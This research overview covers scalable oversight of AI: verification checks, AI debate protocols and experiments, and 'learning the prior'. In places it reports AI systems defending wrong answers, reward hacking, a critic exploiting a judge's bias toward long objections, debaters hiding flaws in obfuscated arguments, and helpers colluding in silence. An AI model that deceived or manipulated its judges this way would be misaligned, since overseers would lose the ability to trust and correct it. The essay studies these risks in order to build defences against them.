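A false claim fails a check if the person does the check correctly and the check exposes the error, which has a probability of at least c(1 − q). In the worst case, a false claim passes whenever she makes a mistake. If she does n checks and rejects the claim as soon as one fails, then

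chance of accepting a false claim ≤ (1 − c(1 − q))ⁿ

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (ac)ⁿ

Both quantities shrink as n grows. Extra checks catch more false claims, but each one also gives a true claim another chance to fail. Suppose a person uses Freivalds' check, and that a and c are both 99%:

| Checks | Accepts a wrong product (at most) | Rejects a right product (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 2.0% |
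| 4 | 6.5% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 9.6% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 18.2% |

If the checker wants to accept no more than 5% of wrong products and reject no more than 10% of right ones, she must run exactly five checks to guarantee both. Before rejecting a product, she could repeat any failed check, which would save some right products but also give wrong ones a second chance to pass.

When the person checking makes mistakes, sometimes no number of checks is enough. Zhang and colleagues consider a schedule with 100 requirements and an organiser who does each check correctly 90% of the time. To reduce the chance of accepting a bad schedule to 5%, she would need the schedule to pass 332 random checks. But if every mistake she made led to a rejection, a perfect schedule would have less than one chance in a trillion of passing them all.

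They also compare several small checks with one large one. In their example, a person has the same total effort available for either multiplying two 20-by-20 matrices in full or doing five of Freivalds' checks. They assume that the long multiplication is tiring enough that the person gets it wrong about 6.2% of the time, which exceeds the 5% limit, while the five short checks meet both targets. But when they halve the assumed mental load of the long multiplication, it passes too. Small checks therefore help only if each one is easier by enough to offset their greater number.

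Nobody has measured these numbers in people. Measuring an average success rate wouldn't be enough, because the value of c has to hold even against a helper that makes accurate answers deliberately confusing. At the agency, such a helper could cite the right payslip but bury the relevant line in 40 pages of attachments.

The guarantees also don't apply to ordinary conversation. Zhang and colleagues simulated such a conversation by having one Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, question another, Claude Sonnet 4.6, about its answers. When Sonnet was told to defend wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 12 of them, and 18 when Sonnet was also told to exploit Haiku's limitations as the smaller model. But on harder questions, where Sonnet was trying to answer correctly, Haiku accepted 32% of its wrong initial answers unchanged and 25% of its right ones. Asking questions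 didn't help Haiku distinguish right answers from wrong ones, perhaps because it lacked the knowledge to check the replies.

An experiment with people gives another reason for caution. In factored evaluation, researchers split an argument into steps and show each judge only one, so that nobody has to understand the whole. Zhang and colleagues report that when William Saunders and colleagues tried this in 2020, the judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

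Even careful judges sometimes make mistakes. If each judge correctly approves a sound step 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all ten judges of a sound ten-step argument will approve it only about 60% of the time. Judges who each see only one step can also miss an inconsistency between steps. Suppose an argument for denying a benefit calculates the applicant's income before tax in its second step, then compares "income" with a limit on after-tax income in its seventh. Each step could look correct to its judge, and the applicant would still lose a benefit she was entitled to.

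## Letting two helpers argue before a limited judge

The judges of that ten-step argument missed its flaw because each saw only one step. A second helper that had read the whole argument, and stood to gain by defeating it, could have told a single judge to compare the second step with the seventh. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed overseeing powerful AI systems through debate, in which two helpers argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge more limited than either decides who wins. Each helper can win only if the other loses, so each has a reason to look for the other's mistakes.

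Suppose one helper tells the director that no file was altered and the other says that one was. The second helper must then name the file, and the director can settle the dispute quickly by asking the employer for its copy of the payslip, even though the first helper's claim covers 10 million files. If the helpers disagree about whether any two files contradict each other, the second helper must name two files, and the director can read both in twenty minutes. A single helper that found nothing gave her nothing to check. If an opponent names no file either, she at least knows that a helper with a motive to find an altered file did not produce one. This is good evidence that no file was altered if the opponent was capable of finding one.

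No single file can refute the claim that fewer than 2% of the million denials are wrong. But suppose one helper counts 15,000 wrong denials and the other counts 25,000. The director splits the denials into two halves and asks both helpers how many are wrong in each. Because their totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half. She splits that half again and keeps going. After 20 splits, the helpers disagree about a single denial, and she reads that file to see who is right.

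### Checking one gate in a billion

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of a debate a judge has to read. They define a question's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the input data and the debaters' messages, to always reach the right verdict if the honest side plays well. Their main tool is cross-examination, in which one side writes out every step of a computation and the other names one faulty step.

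They describe the computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Suppose Alice claims that the circuit's final output is 0 and Bob claims that it is 1:

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob names a gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. If Alice's own list ends in 1, he can simply point to that.
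3. The judge reads Bob's choice, then looks up Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs.
4. If the gate's value is wrong for those inputs, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

If the correct output is 0, Alice can write the true value of every gate, and Bob has no faulty gate to name. If the correct output is 1, a list that ends in 0 must contain a faulty gate, because the list would end in 1 if every value followed from its gate's inputs. Bob can find the fault by working forward from the input data until he reaches Alice's first wrong value.

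Each bit of a gate's number halves the gates that Bob could mean, so naming one of s gates takes log₂ s bits. The gate's value adds one bit and its inputs add two:

bits the judge reads ≤ log₂ s + 3

A billion is about 2³⁰, so the judge of a billion-gate computation reads about 33 bits. For two billion gates, she reads 34. Alice still has to write a billion values, and Bob has to search them.

Some computations need little memory but run for so long that Alice could never write out every step. Instead, she can state what the memory contains halfway through. Bob says which half contains the error, Alice states the memory's contents at the midpoint of that half, and they continue until only one step is left. Checking this exchange is itself a computation of manageable size, so the debaters can cross-examine each other about the check, and the judge doesn't have to read the whole exchange.

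Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length are exactly those in a class called PSPACE/poly. These are roughly the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, if it can also consult a prepared hint that depends only on the input's length. The judge can't read many fewer bits than this. If she read 20 bits, choosing each one based on those before it, she could reach only about a million different positions in the input. A question whose answer could depend on any one of a million bits therefore requires her to read at least 20.

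These results depend on three assumptions:

- Everyone agrees on an exact, formal question and on the circuit that answers it.
- The judge reads every bit correctly.
- The honest debater can find any fault. The proofs give both debaters unlimited computing power.

The agency's income rule meets the first assumption, but the claim "this disability seriously limits the applicant's work" does not. The second assumption matters less here because the judge makes only one check, so her mistakes can't build up as they did over many rounds of Freivalds' check. However, her accuracy on the step she is most likely to misjudge matters more than her average accuracy, because a dishonest debater can choose that step.

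### Steps that need human judgment

Three years earlier, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) had introduced protocols that don't require an all-powerful honest debater. The honest side needs only slightly more computing power than the task itself takes, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The protocols also work when some steps depend on an oracle, such as a caseworker's judgment, because an opponent can point to a single false answer among millions.

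One helper writes out the whole argument in enough detail that a person could check it all, given enough time. The other picks one step, and a person judges only that step. If people's judgments never vary, the number of judgments needed does not grow with the argument's length.

Because people's judgments vary, the researchers also give a version in which the first helper predicts how likely a person is to agree with each step. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Suppose the helper excludes a trial and predicts that three-quarters of people would say the trial has a clear flaw. If the opponent objects, human raters look at the trial, and the helper wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

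The protocol allows little error in any one prediction, because tiny errors in many predictions could add up over a long argument. How much it allows depends on a number, K, which limits how much changes in individual judgments can change the final result. If K is 1, shifting every judgment's probability by up to one percentage point shifts the result's probability by less than one point. Even then, the published protocol has raters test the disputed prediction to within about a sixth of a percentage point. Its formula calls for about 20 million ratings, though this number doesn't grow with the length of the argument. A practical version could presumably accept a looser test.

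As in an interactive proof, the honest helper also has to predict human judgments very accurately. If it mislabeled 1% of a million denials, an opponent could defeat a true claim by pointing to any one of those 10,000 mistakes. The director could require an objection to show more than a single mistake. If the first helper says that 1% of the denials are wrong, the opponent would have to list more than 10,000 other wrong denials, and the director could check a random sample of the list.

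### Choosing between two models

Competing helpers can also make it cheaper to compare AI models. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, imagine a researcher choosing between two models that predict how proteins interact. To find out whether a prediction is right, she has to make the proteins and photograph them with an electron microscope, which is expensive. She has two provers, at least one of them honest. In the simplest protocol:

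1. She sends both provers a random sample of proteins.
2. Each prover reports the two models' predictions and the true result for every protein.
3. If the reports differ, she picks one difference and checks it herself.
4. She takes the other values from the prover who was right and chooses the model with fewer errors.

She does at most one experiment, however large the sample is.

This doesn't work well if the two models nearly always agree. Suppose the agency is choosing between two models that differ on only 1,000 of its 10 million files. A random sample of 480 files would probably include none of those 1,000, as with the doctored payslips. The sample should come only from the files on which the models differ, and Canetti and colleagues designed a protocol that prevents a dishonest prover from skewing it. If all inputs are equally likely and each answer is simply right or wrong, the researcher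 still checks only one true answer and will very probably choose a model whose error rate is at most slightly higher than the better model's. With a single prover, she would have to check almost every possible input to get a comparable guarantee.

The provers may need an enormous amount of computing to do this, and Canetti and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no general protocol can avoid it. This would be easier for the agency, because a computer could run both systems on every file and list the differences. It would be harder to guarantee that one prover is honest and makes no mistakes. If the honest prover got one value wrong and the director happened to check it, she would accept the liar's values for everything else.

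### Flaws that neither side can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described what they called the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can win even when its opponent knows the conclusion is false. Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps. One step is false, but neither she nor her opponent, Bob, can tell which. Bob has to name a step, so he guesses, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. If he misses, the judge finds the step sound and rules for Alice.

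*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. Alice claims that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two huge primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. Alice divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one does, but to name it he would have to factor the number, which could take longer than anyone can wait. If he picks a range at random, Alice divides it into smaller ranges and makes the same claim again.

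The judge can't solve this by ruling against Alice whenever Bob insists there is a flaw somewhere, because he could say the same about a sound argument. The judge also can't accept the argument just because each step looks nearly certain. If each of the 1,000 steps has an independent 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is only about 37%.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out every detail, so Bob can check each step. For the prime number, she would have to show every division. But this gives up much of the efficiency gained by letting the debaters expand only the part they disagreed about.

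### Asking for probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false step. Alice then picks one of these claims and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she picked until they reach one a person can judge. If Alice has the direction right, she earns more the further off Bob's estimate is.

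Bob can say that exactly one of the 1,000 steps is false and that each has a 99.9% chance of being true. If Alice can't find the false step either, she will almost always pick a true one, where his estimate is too low by only a tenth of a percentage point, so she gains almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always do about this well on average with computing power comparable to Alice's, as long as she divides each claim into only a few parts at a time.

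An honest Alice can lose too, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every part of a sound argument. To win reliably, she needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. The researchers measure this with a number, ρ. If each part differs from the truth with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρε.

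Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. About 100 of those 400 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so each would need a 25% chance of being wrong before the conclusion was sure to change. This makes ρ equal to 4. If an argument needs all of its 1,000 steps and exactly one step always fails, a 0.1% chance of error in each step is enough to make the conclusion certain to be false, so ρ is 1,000.

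The current version of the theorem dates from July 2026. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and they are now co-authors of the paper.

The claim "No file was altered" is extremely unstable because it depends on all 10 million files. An honest helper would struggle to defend it in prover-estimator debate without a different argument, such as a matching cryptographic fingerprint. In ordinary debate, the director would accept the claim if the opponent couldn't name an altered file, even if one existed. So she has to decide whether it would be worse to accept a false claim because nobody can find its flaw or to reject a true one because nobody can support it firmly enough.

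### Judges who could not read the story

Irving, Christiano and Amodei had tested debate only in a basic experiment on images of handwritten digits when they proposed it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested it with people in every role, using questions about science-fiction stories roughly 28,000 characters long. Two debaters read the story, and one defended the right answer while the other defended a wrong one. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine.

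Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate. In a comparison group, where a single adviser who had read the story defended one of the two answers, chosen at random, judges were right 74% of the time. Debates were also about a third shorter than the single-adviser sessions.

The reasons for the judges' mistakes suggest that more skilled debaters and advisers would widen this gap. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. When judges heard from a single adviser, 52% of their errors came from the adviser obscuring the evidence, which a more skilled adviser could do better. But when GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate did no better than a single adviser.

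Akbir Khan and colleagues had more success with AI debaters in 2024, again with judges who couldn't see the story. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% without help to 88%, and that of weaker AI judges from 48% to 76%. Debate also beat a single adviser, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues extended the tests to subjects such as mathematics, code and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. Judges still tended to do better with debate than with a single adviser, but not consistently better than when they answered alone.

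Much of debate's benefit in these experiments may therefore have come from finding the right passages for a judge who hadn't read the text. That would be less useful for supervising an AI that reasons better than people do, but it is close to what the director needs. The single advisers were also a weak comparison, because the researchers made them defend a wrong answer half the time. A real adviser might be honest far more often.

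### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used a fairer comparison. One AI model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right, with or without a critic that could agree or disagree with the first model. Adding the critic made the judge better at separating right answers from wrong ones in three of five model pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point measure. It made no difference in the other two.

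In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so the agency might not need long debates.

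Results with human judges remain mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate worked better than a single adviser for judging claims about COVID-19. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time after debates, compared with 78.5% for AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about scientific developments such as nuclear fusion and lab-grown embryo models. The debaters were two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

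The improvement was statistically significant, but the final accuracy was low for a choice between two statements. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and coin tosses could easily produce 53 right answers out of 92. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight for confident ones, gave an accuracy of 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate in groups before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy.

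Debate had less predictable effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and the larger models probably knew many of the facts already.

Developers increasingly train models on the verdicts of AI judges, and a model may learn to fool the judge instead of doing the task well (reward hacking). Debate can also reduce this problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one of Google's Gemini models on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers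 instead of the judge's verdicts gave 77.3%.

The lack of a decline matters more than the higher peak, because people without an answer key, like the director, would not know when to stop the training.

### Persuasion and truth

Debate relies on the idea that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. This might not hold if the judge is swayed by a helper's skill at arguing as well as by the evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with detective stories. Two AI debaters each accused a different suspect, only one of whom was guilty. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to add professional jargon, fallacies, length or early framing that might anchor the judge's opinion.

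Among 369 participants, these changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. None of the four techniques had a significant effect alone. The study used only four stories. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so an ordinary debater's rhetoric might have less effect. Only one side used the techniques, and the effects might have partly cancelled out if both had.

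Kenton and colleagues saw a model learn this kind of manipulation by itself. In early training runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to impose limits of up to 150 words, though they acknowledge that some good objections need more. They think a critic trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it.

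On the other hand, Khan's judges became more accurate when both debaters became more persuasive. This may be because the judges could rely on genuine quotations, while Carro's had only the debaters' word for most facts. The experiments differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. But the explanation fits Elasky and colleagues' results, where debate helped judges who tested the critic's claims. It also fits the theory, since rhetoric has little effect on a judge who looks up one gate. The director would do well to require each objection to point to a file she can read, and to ignore arguments that don't.

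### When the opponent says nothing

Unlike an interactive proof, which protects the verifier even if the only prover is dishonest, debate can't protect the director if both helpers are wrong or both want to deceive her. If neither notices a forged payslip, she will hear no objection, just as she would if every file were genuine. Models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. In Kenton's training experiment, a single model played both sides, and two copies of one model may be particularly likely to miss the same forgery.

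The helpers could also share an interest in staying silent. If one company built both, exposing a fault in the archive might embarrass that company. Debate is supposed to prevent such silence by rewarding whichever helper exposes the other, but this works only if the reward for winning outweighs whatever the helper would gain by staying silent. The agency could reduce the risk by letting a claimants' organisation choose the helper that argues against denials, and by giving that helper access to employers' records that the other hasn't seen.

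The director can also test how far to trust an opponent's silence by planting 60 altered files in a copy of the archive, as the agency could plant errors for its human reviewers. If the opponent found all 60 without recognising them as a test, she could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of alterations like those.

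## Replacing the data with assumptions a person can judge

A director can settle a debate about an altered payslip by reading one file, but some disagreements can't be settled that way. Suppose the agency wants to help tenants before they lose their homes, and its old files record which applicants were evicted within a year. One helper predicts that a seasonal worker with rent arrears will lose her home, and another predicts that she will keep it. If both rely on faint patterns across 10 million files, neither can name a file to settle it. Beth Barnes, who studied debate at OpenAI, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that debaters would otherwise have to go over the data again for every question of this kind.

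In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (2020) wanted to know what a person would believe after reading a dataset that is too large to read. He proposed having a machine search for a short text that would let her predict as if she had read the whole dataset.

### Three versions of the problem

The usual approach is to train a neural network on old cases with known outcomes and then apply it to new ones. But many patterns can fit the old cases, and which one the network learns depends partly on how its developers trained it. Christiano describes this as a strange prior, a prior being what someone believes before seeing the data. The network's prior may favour patterns that a person would find absurd.

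He starts with two easy situations. If there are few old cases and few new ones, a person can read all the old ones, learn what she can and forecast each new one herself. If there are few old cases but many new ones, people can forecast a random sample of the new ones, and a model can learn to imitate their forecasts and forecast the rest. The model only has to handle cases like those in its sample. People decide how lessons from the old cases apply to the new ones.

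In the hard case, there are too many old cases to read. Christiano proposes a search for a few pages of background material, Z:

1. A machine proposes a version of Z.
2. People judge how likely Z is to be true, without looking at the dataset. This is Prior(Z).
3. People assume that Z is true and forecast the outcome, y, of one case, x, at a time. A model, f, learns to imitate these forecasts.
4. The machine scores Z on the whole dataset and looks for a version with a higher score.
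5. People use the best version to forecast a random sample of the new cases, and a model imitates them on the rest.

The score is

log Prior(Z) + the sum of log f(y | x, Z) over all the old cases

Here f(y | x, Z) is the probability that a person who believed Z would have assigned to the actual outcome. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the score follows Bayes' rule for updating a belief on evidence.

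At the agency, Z might include the assumptions that landlords rarely go to court over less than two months' arrears and that seasonal workers' arrears usually peak in March. A caseworker could read five pages of such assumptions in about ten minutes and then apply them to one file at a time.

To check whether the helper exaggerated how well Z predicts evictions, the director could have caseworkers apply Z to a few hundred randomly chosen old files with the outcomes hidden. She couldn't tell whether a better Z existed, but if a rival helper proposed one, she could compare the two on the same files.

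*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explains why this is safer than asking a machine to predict evictions and justify its predictions. The machine's justification need not match its real reasoning. In Christiano's scheme, people make the predictions from Z, so a persuasive but false Z should lead them to predict badly.

### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates the scheme with photographs of dogs. The people labelling them know what dogs are but can't recognise every breed. Every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs are on grass. A network might learn that a picture with a lot of white in its lower half shows a husky. A person would find it much more plausible that huskies are large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves.

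In Barnes's example, both rules fit the labelled photographs equally well, so the person's prior decides between them. Sanghyeon Seo, a commenter, gives a similar example in which 50 soldiers have beaten 5 and 150 have beaten 15. The rule could be that the larger army wins, that an even number beats an odd one, or that an army wins if it is exactly ten times as large as its opponent. All three fit perfectly, but only the first predicts who will win when 50 soldiers fight 10, and it is the only one most people would take seriously.

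The prior has less influence if the rules fit slightly differently. Suppose that a person gives the correct label on each labelled photograph a probability of 0.99 when using the snow rule and 0.97 when using the wolf-like description. With natural logarithms, the description's score on 100 images is ln 0.2 + 100 × ln 0.97, or about −4.7, and the rule with the score closer to zero is preferred.

| Assumption | Prior | Fit per image | Score on 100 images | Score on 1,000 images |
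|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies stand on snow | 0.001 | 0.99 | −7.9 | −17.0 |
| Huskies are large, fluffy, wolf-like dogs | 0.2 | 0.97 | −4.7 | −32.1 |

The sensible description wins on 100 images, but the snow rule overtakes it at about 260 and is far ahead by 1,000. This happens because the person's judgment counts only once, while every image adds to the snow rule's advantage. To make the snow rule lose on 1,000 images, she would have had to give it a prior below about one in 3.6 billion. Few people could say whether a rule deserves odds of one in a thousand or one in several billion.

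If the new photographs were like the old ones, choosing the snow rule would be right, because it predicts better. The rule fails only when a husky stands on grass, and more photographs of huskies on snow can't reveal that failure. So a person's sense of what is plausible can settle a choice between rules that fit about equally well, but a large dataset will outweigh that judgment if the implausible rule fits even slightly better.

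A better text could solve this problem, if the machine could find one. It might say that huskies are large, fluffy, wolf-like dogs and that the photographs in this collection nearly always show them on snow. If this text fitted the data as well as the snow rule and had a prior of 0.02, it would be 20 times as probable as the snow rule, however many images the machine had seen. A person who read it would also know not to expect snow in other collections.

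Barnes raised a harder case on AXRP. Z could be an instruction to copy the answers of a large neural network. People who followed it would do very well on the old cases but would have no idea whether to trust the network on new ones. If copying had a fit of 0.995, it would overtake the wolf-like description after about 750 images, even if a person gave it a prior of only one in a billion. Many people would give it a much higher prior, since networks are often right. Barnes hopes that a text explaining what the network knows could beat one that merely defers to it, but said it was "very confusing" how to arrange this.

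In a comment on Barnes's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that people are very bad at assigning priors even to fairly simple statements, and that this is the main reason they need science. Barnes replied that science mostly provides more data, and people still have to choose among the infinitely many theories that fit the data. She also suggested asking people only which of two texts is more plausible, which is easier than giving a probability.

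The husky numbers partly support both of them. If the person had given the snow rule a prior of one in a million instead of one in a thousand, it would have become the most probable rule after about 600 images instead of 260. With 10 million files, the prior would hardly affect the result, whether it was right or wrong by that much.

### Whether the scheme still depends on the model

Christiano's last step uses a neural network to imitate people's forecasts, and a commenter, ESRogs, asked whether this brought back the network's strange prior. Christiano replied that the network would be learning from a random sample of the cases it had to forecast, and that networks work well under those conditions. In the agency's case, people would judge how a change in the law affects evictions, and the model would copy their judgment instead of having to work out the effect itself.

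Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, pointed out that a random sample can miss rare failures. Suppose a model trains on 100,000 human answers and then answers a million more questions, and each question in both sets has a one-in-a-million chance of a disastrous answer. Training has a 90% chance of finishing without a disaster, but the later questions have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Christiano agreed that the scheme limits only the average error and that rare failures need a separate remedy. The director faces the same difficulty in trying to find a few doctored payslips with a sample of 480 files.

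### When the assumptions fill a library

A few pages can't hold everything a large network learns. Christiano therefore suggested that Z might have to be a library of facts and rules of thumb. One person would need about 35 working years to read a library of a billion words, so the director would need help with Z as well as with the files.

Iterated amplification is one form of help. As Barnes described it on AXRP, a model first learns to imitate a person doing a task. The person then takes on a harder task and gives parts of it to the model, and a new model learns to imitate the two together. Repeating this produces models that imitate larger and larger teams. If the first model could handle a 1,000-word passage, and each round let a person divide a task among ten assistants, six rounds would cover a billion words.

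The director would see only ten answers. A detail in one passage would have to be included in six successive reports to reach her. If each report had an independent 95% chance of including it, the detail would reach her only about 74% of the time. Two passages that contradicted each other might also go to different assistants, just as the two parents' files went to different caseworkers.

She might still be able to check the help she got on a single forecast. Two helpers could debate what the library implies about one tenant and quote a few paragraphs for her to read. But she would also have to judge whether the whole library was plausible, and a few paragraphs can't show that. If she took a helper's word for it, she would again be trusting something she couldn't verify.

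In 2022 Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger examined this problem in a discussion called "Learning the smooth prior". *Notes on Learning the Prior*, from the same year, explains their reasoning. The simplest meaning of Prior(Z) is the probability that every statement in Z is true. As with the 1,000-step argument in a debate, a long list of unrelated statements is unlikely to all be true even if each one is nearly certain. But if Z contained 1,000 rewordings of one statement that was 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them were true would still be about 99%. The person therefore has to know how the statements depend on one another as well as how likely each one is.

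Irving gave a reason to doubt that she could sort them into separate groups. A language model can turn a sentence about huskies into one about ripe tomatoes through many small changes. Each sentence is closely related to the next, but the first and last are unrelated, so there is no obvious place to divide them.

Irving also considered whether people could judge a few statements at a time and combine the results. The notes show with a four-sided die why this can fail. Here is a slightly modified version:

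- The roll is 1 or 2.
- The roll is 1 or 3.
- The roll is 2 or 3.

Each statement is true half the time, and any two are true together a quarter of the time, but all three can never be true together. If the last statement were "the roll is 1 or 4", the probabilities for single statements and pairs would be the same, but all three would be true together a quarter of the time. Someone who checked only pairs couldn't tell these cases apart. They would also miss the contradiction between the three siblings who each claimed to provide half of their mother's care.

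A dishonest debater could therefore use true statements about pairs to support a false claim about the whole. Irving and Shah thought researchers needed to learn when such shortcuts fail, so that they could allow a margin for error. The notes raised the question of whether it was time to give up on the approach and study networks directly, but did not settle it.

### Knowledge that does not fit into words

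The commenter jon_crescent asked Christiano whether using models to read a large Z meant relying on them in unfamiliar conditions again. Christiano replied that developers could train separate models for the old and new cases, or one model on both, so that no model trained only on the old cases had to handle the new ones. But he had become less optimistic about using a large text as Z, and now thought Z would probably have to resemble the structure of the network that people were trying to replace.

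Explaining his reasons in an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, Christiano described Z as a reference manual that people would trust while doing a task, and said "you're completely screwed if that manual is in text". A network with a billion numbers might simulate how atoms move. Reading those numbers aloud at one a second would take about 139 working years. Even someone who knew where all the atoms were wouldn't know where the people were. A network may also recognise a book partly from a particular kind of curve, which takes far more space to describe in words than to store as numbers.

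For some problems, a short text would be enough. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a hypothetical world with machine learning but without Newtonian mechanics. People there could record the planets' positions for a few hundred days and train a model to predict them accurately. jon_crescent suggested that Z in this case might be the laws of physics, which fit on a page and also explain falling apples. Nobody knows whether the causes of eviction could be summarised as briefly.

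The title refers to an earlier essay by Christiano about inaccessible information, which is information that a model may use but that people can't check directly or reliably get the model to report. For example, a model that predicts what Alice will say next may represent what she is thinking. People can compare its predictions with what she says, but not with her thoughts. If they train it to answer questions about her thoughts, they can reward only answers that seem right to them. The notes explain Christiano's worry that learning which answers would satisfy people might be simpler for a network than learning to report the truth.

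He hoped that learning the prior would help, because people could read in Z some of what would otherwise stay hidden in a network. The problem remains if Z can't hold it all. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what security cameras will show. Some plans would make the cameras show a happy scene while something terrible happened, and the model might contain information about the terrible event even though its predicted images looked fine. At the agency, a model that predicts next year's files might also predict perfect rent receipts from a landlord because it has learned that the landlord forges them.

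Barnes's alternative to a long text is a neural network with written notes on its parts. One part might be labelled as detecting pointed ears and another as detecting fluffy coats. If the part labelled "husky" responded to snow but not to ears, tails or coats, a person would find this suspicious and give the annotated network a low prior. Someone who couldn't see the photographs could still use the ear and coat detectors, whereas a text would have to include instructions for finding an ear from individual pixels.

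The notes would have to be accurate, though. Calling a snow detector a husky detector would cause no errors on the labelled photographs, so a person could catch the mistake only by checking how the parts connect. Barnes acknowledges that it isn't clear what notes would let people understand everything a network knows. Researchers who study the insides of networks face the same problem, and Irving thought a Z made of the network's own numbers was a likely outcome.

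### Readable hypotheses found by machines

Since 2025, researchers have used machines to find short, readable statements about large collections of text. This is much less ambitious than Christiano's scheme, but it does test whether a machine can turn patterns in data into sentences. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes a method that Rajiv Movva and colleagues introduced in 2025:

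1. A sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each text with a few features from a long list, records which features each document has.
2. A statistical model picks the features that best predict an outcome.
3. A language model compares documents that have a feature strongly with documents that lack it, and describes the difference in a sentence.

*Position* (2025), a paper recommending sparse autoencoders for finding unknown patterns, gives the example of predicting which headlines attract readers. The method produces hypotheses such as "headlines that contain a question receive more engagement". Related work applied sparse autoencoder features to people's ratings of AI answers, which developers use to train models, and found that the raters often preferred toxic answers. Someone reading one rating at a time could easily miss this pattern, but once a machine has put it into words, people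 can check it by labeling a sample of answers as toxic or not and counting how often raters preferred the toxic ones.

Some of the hypotheses in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) are easy to understand. One is that Grok-4's answers ask the user for more context, with a measured difference of 45.6 from GPT-5. Another concerns punctuation marks at the end of a sentence or block of code, often followed by a new line. Anyone can read this second hypothesis, but it is hard to see how a person could judge its plausibility before looking at the data.

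A readable description might also be wrong about the feature it describes. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains a common check, in which a language model is given only the description and predicts where the feature will appear in a new text. Researchers then measure how closely the predictions match the feature's real activity. The paper's readable signs of AI-written text were good enough to make strong detectors. But a description could pass this check perfectly and still identify a coincidence. For example, "this picture contains snow" might be an excellent description of the feature a network uses to find huskies, even though the snow is only the background in its husky photos.

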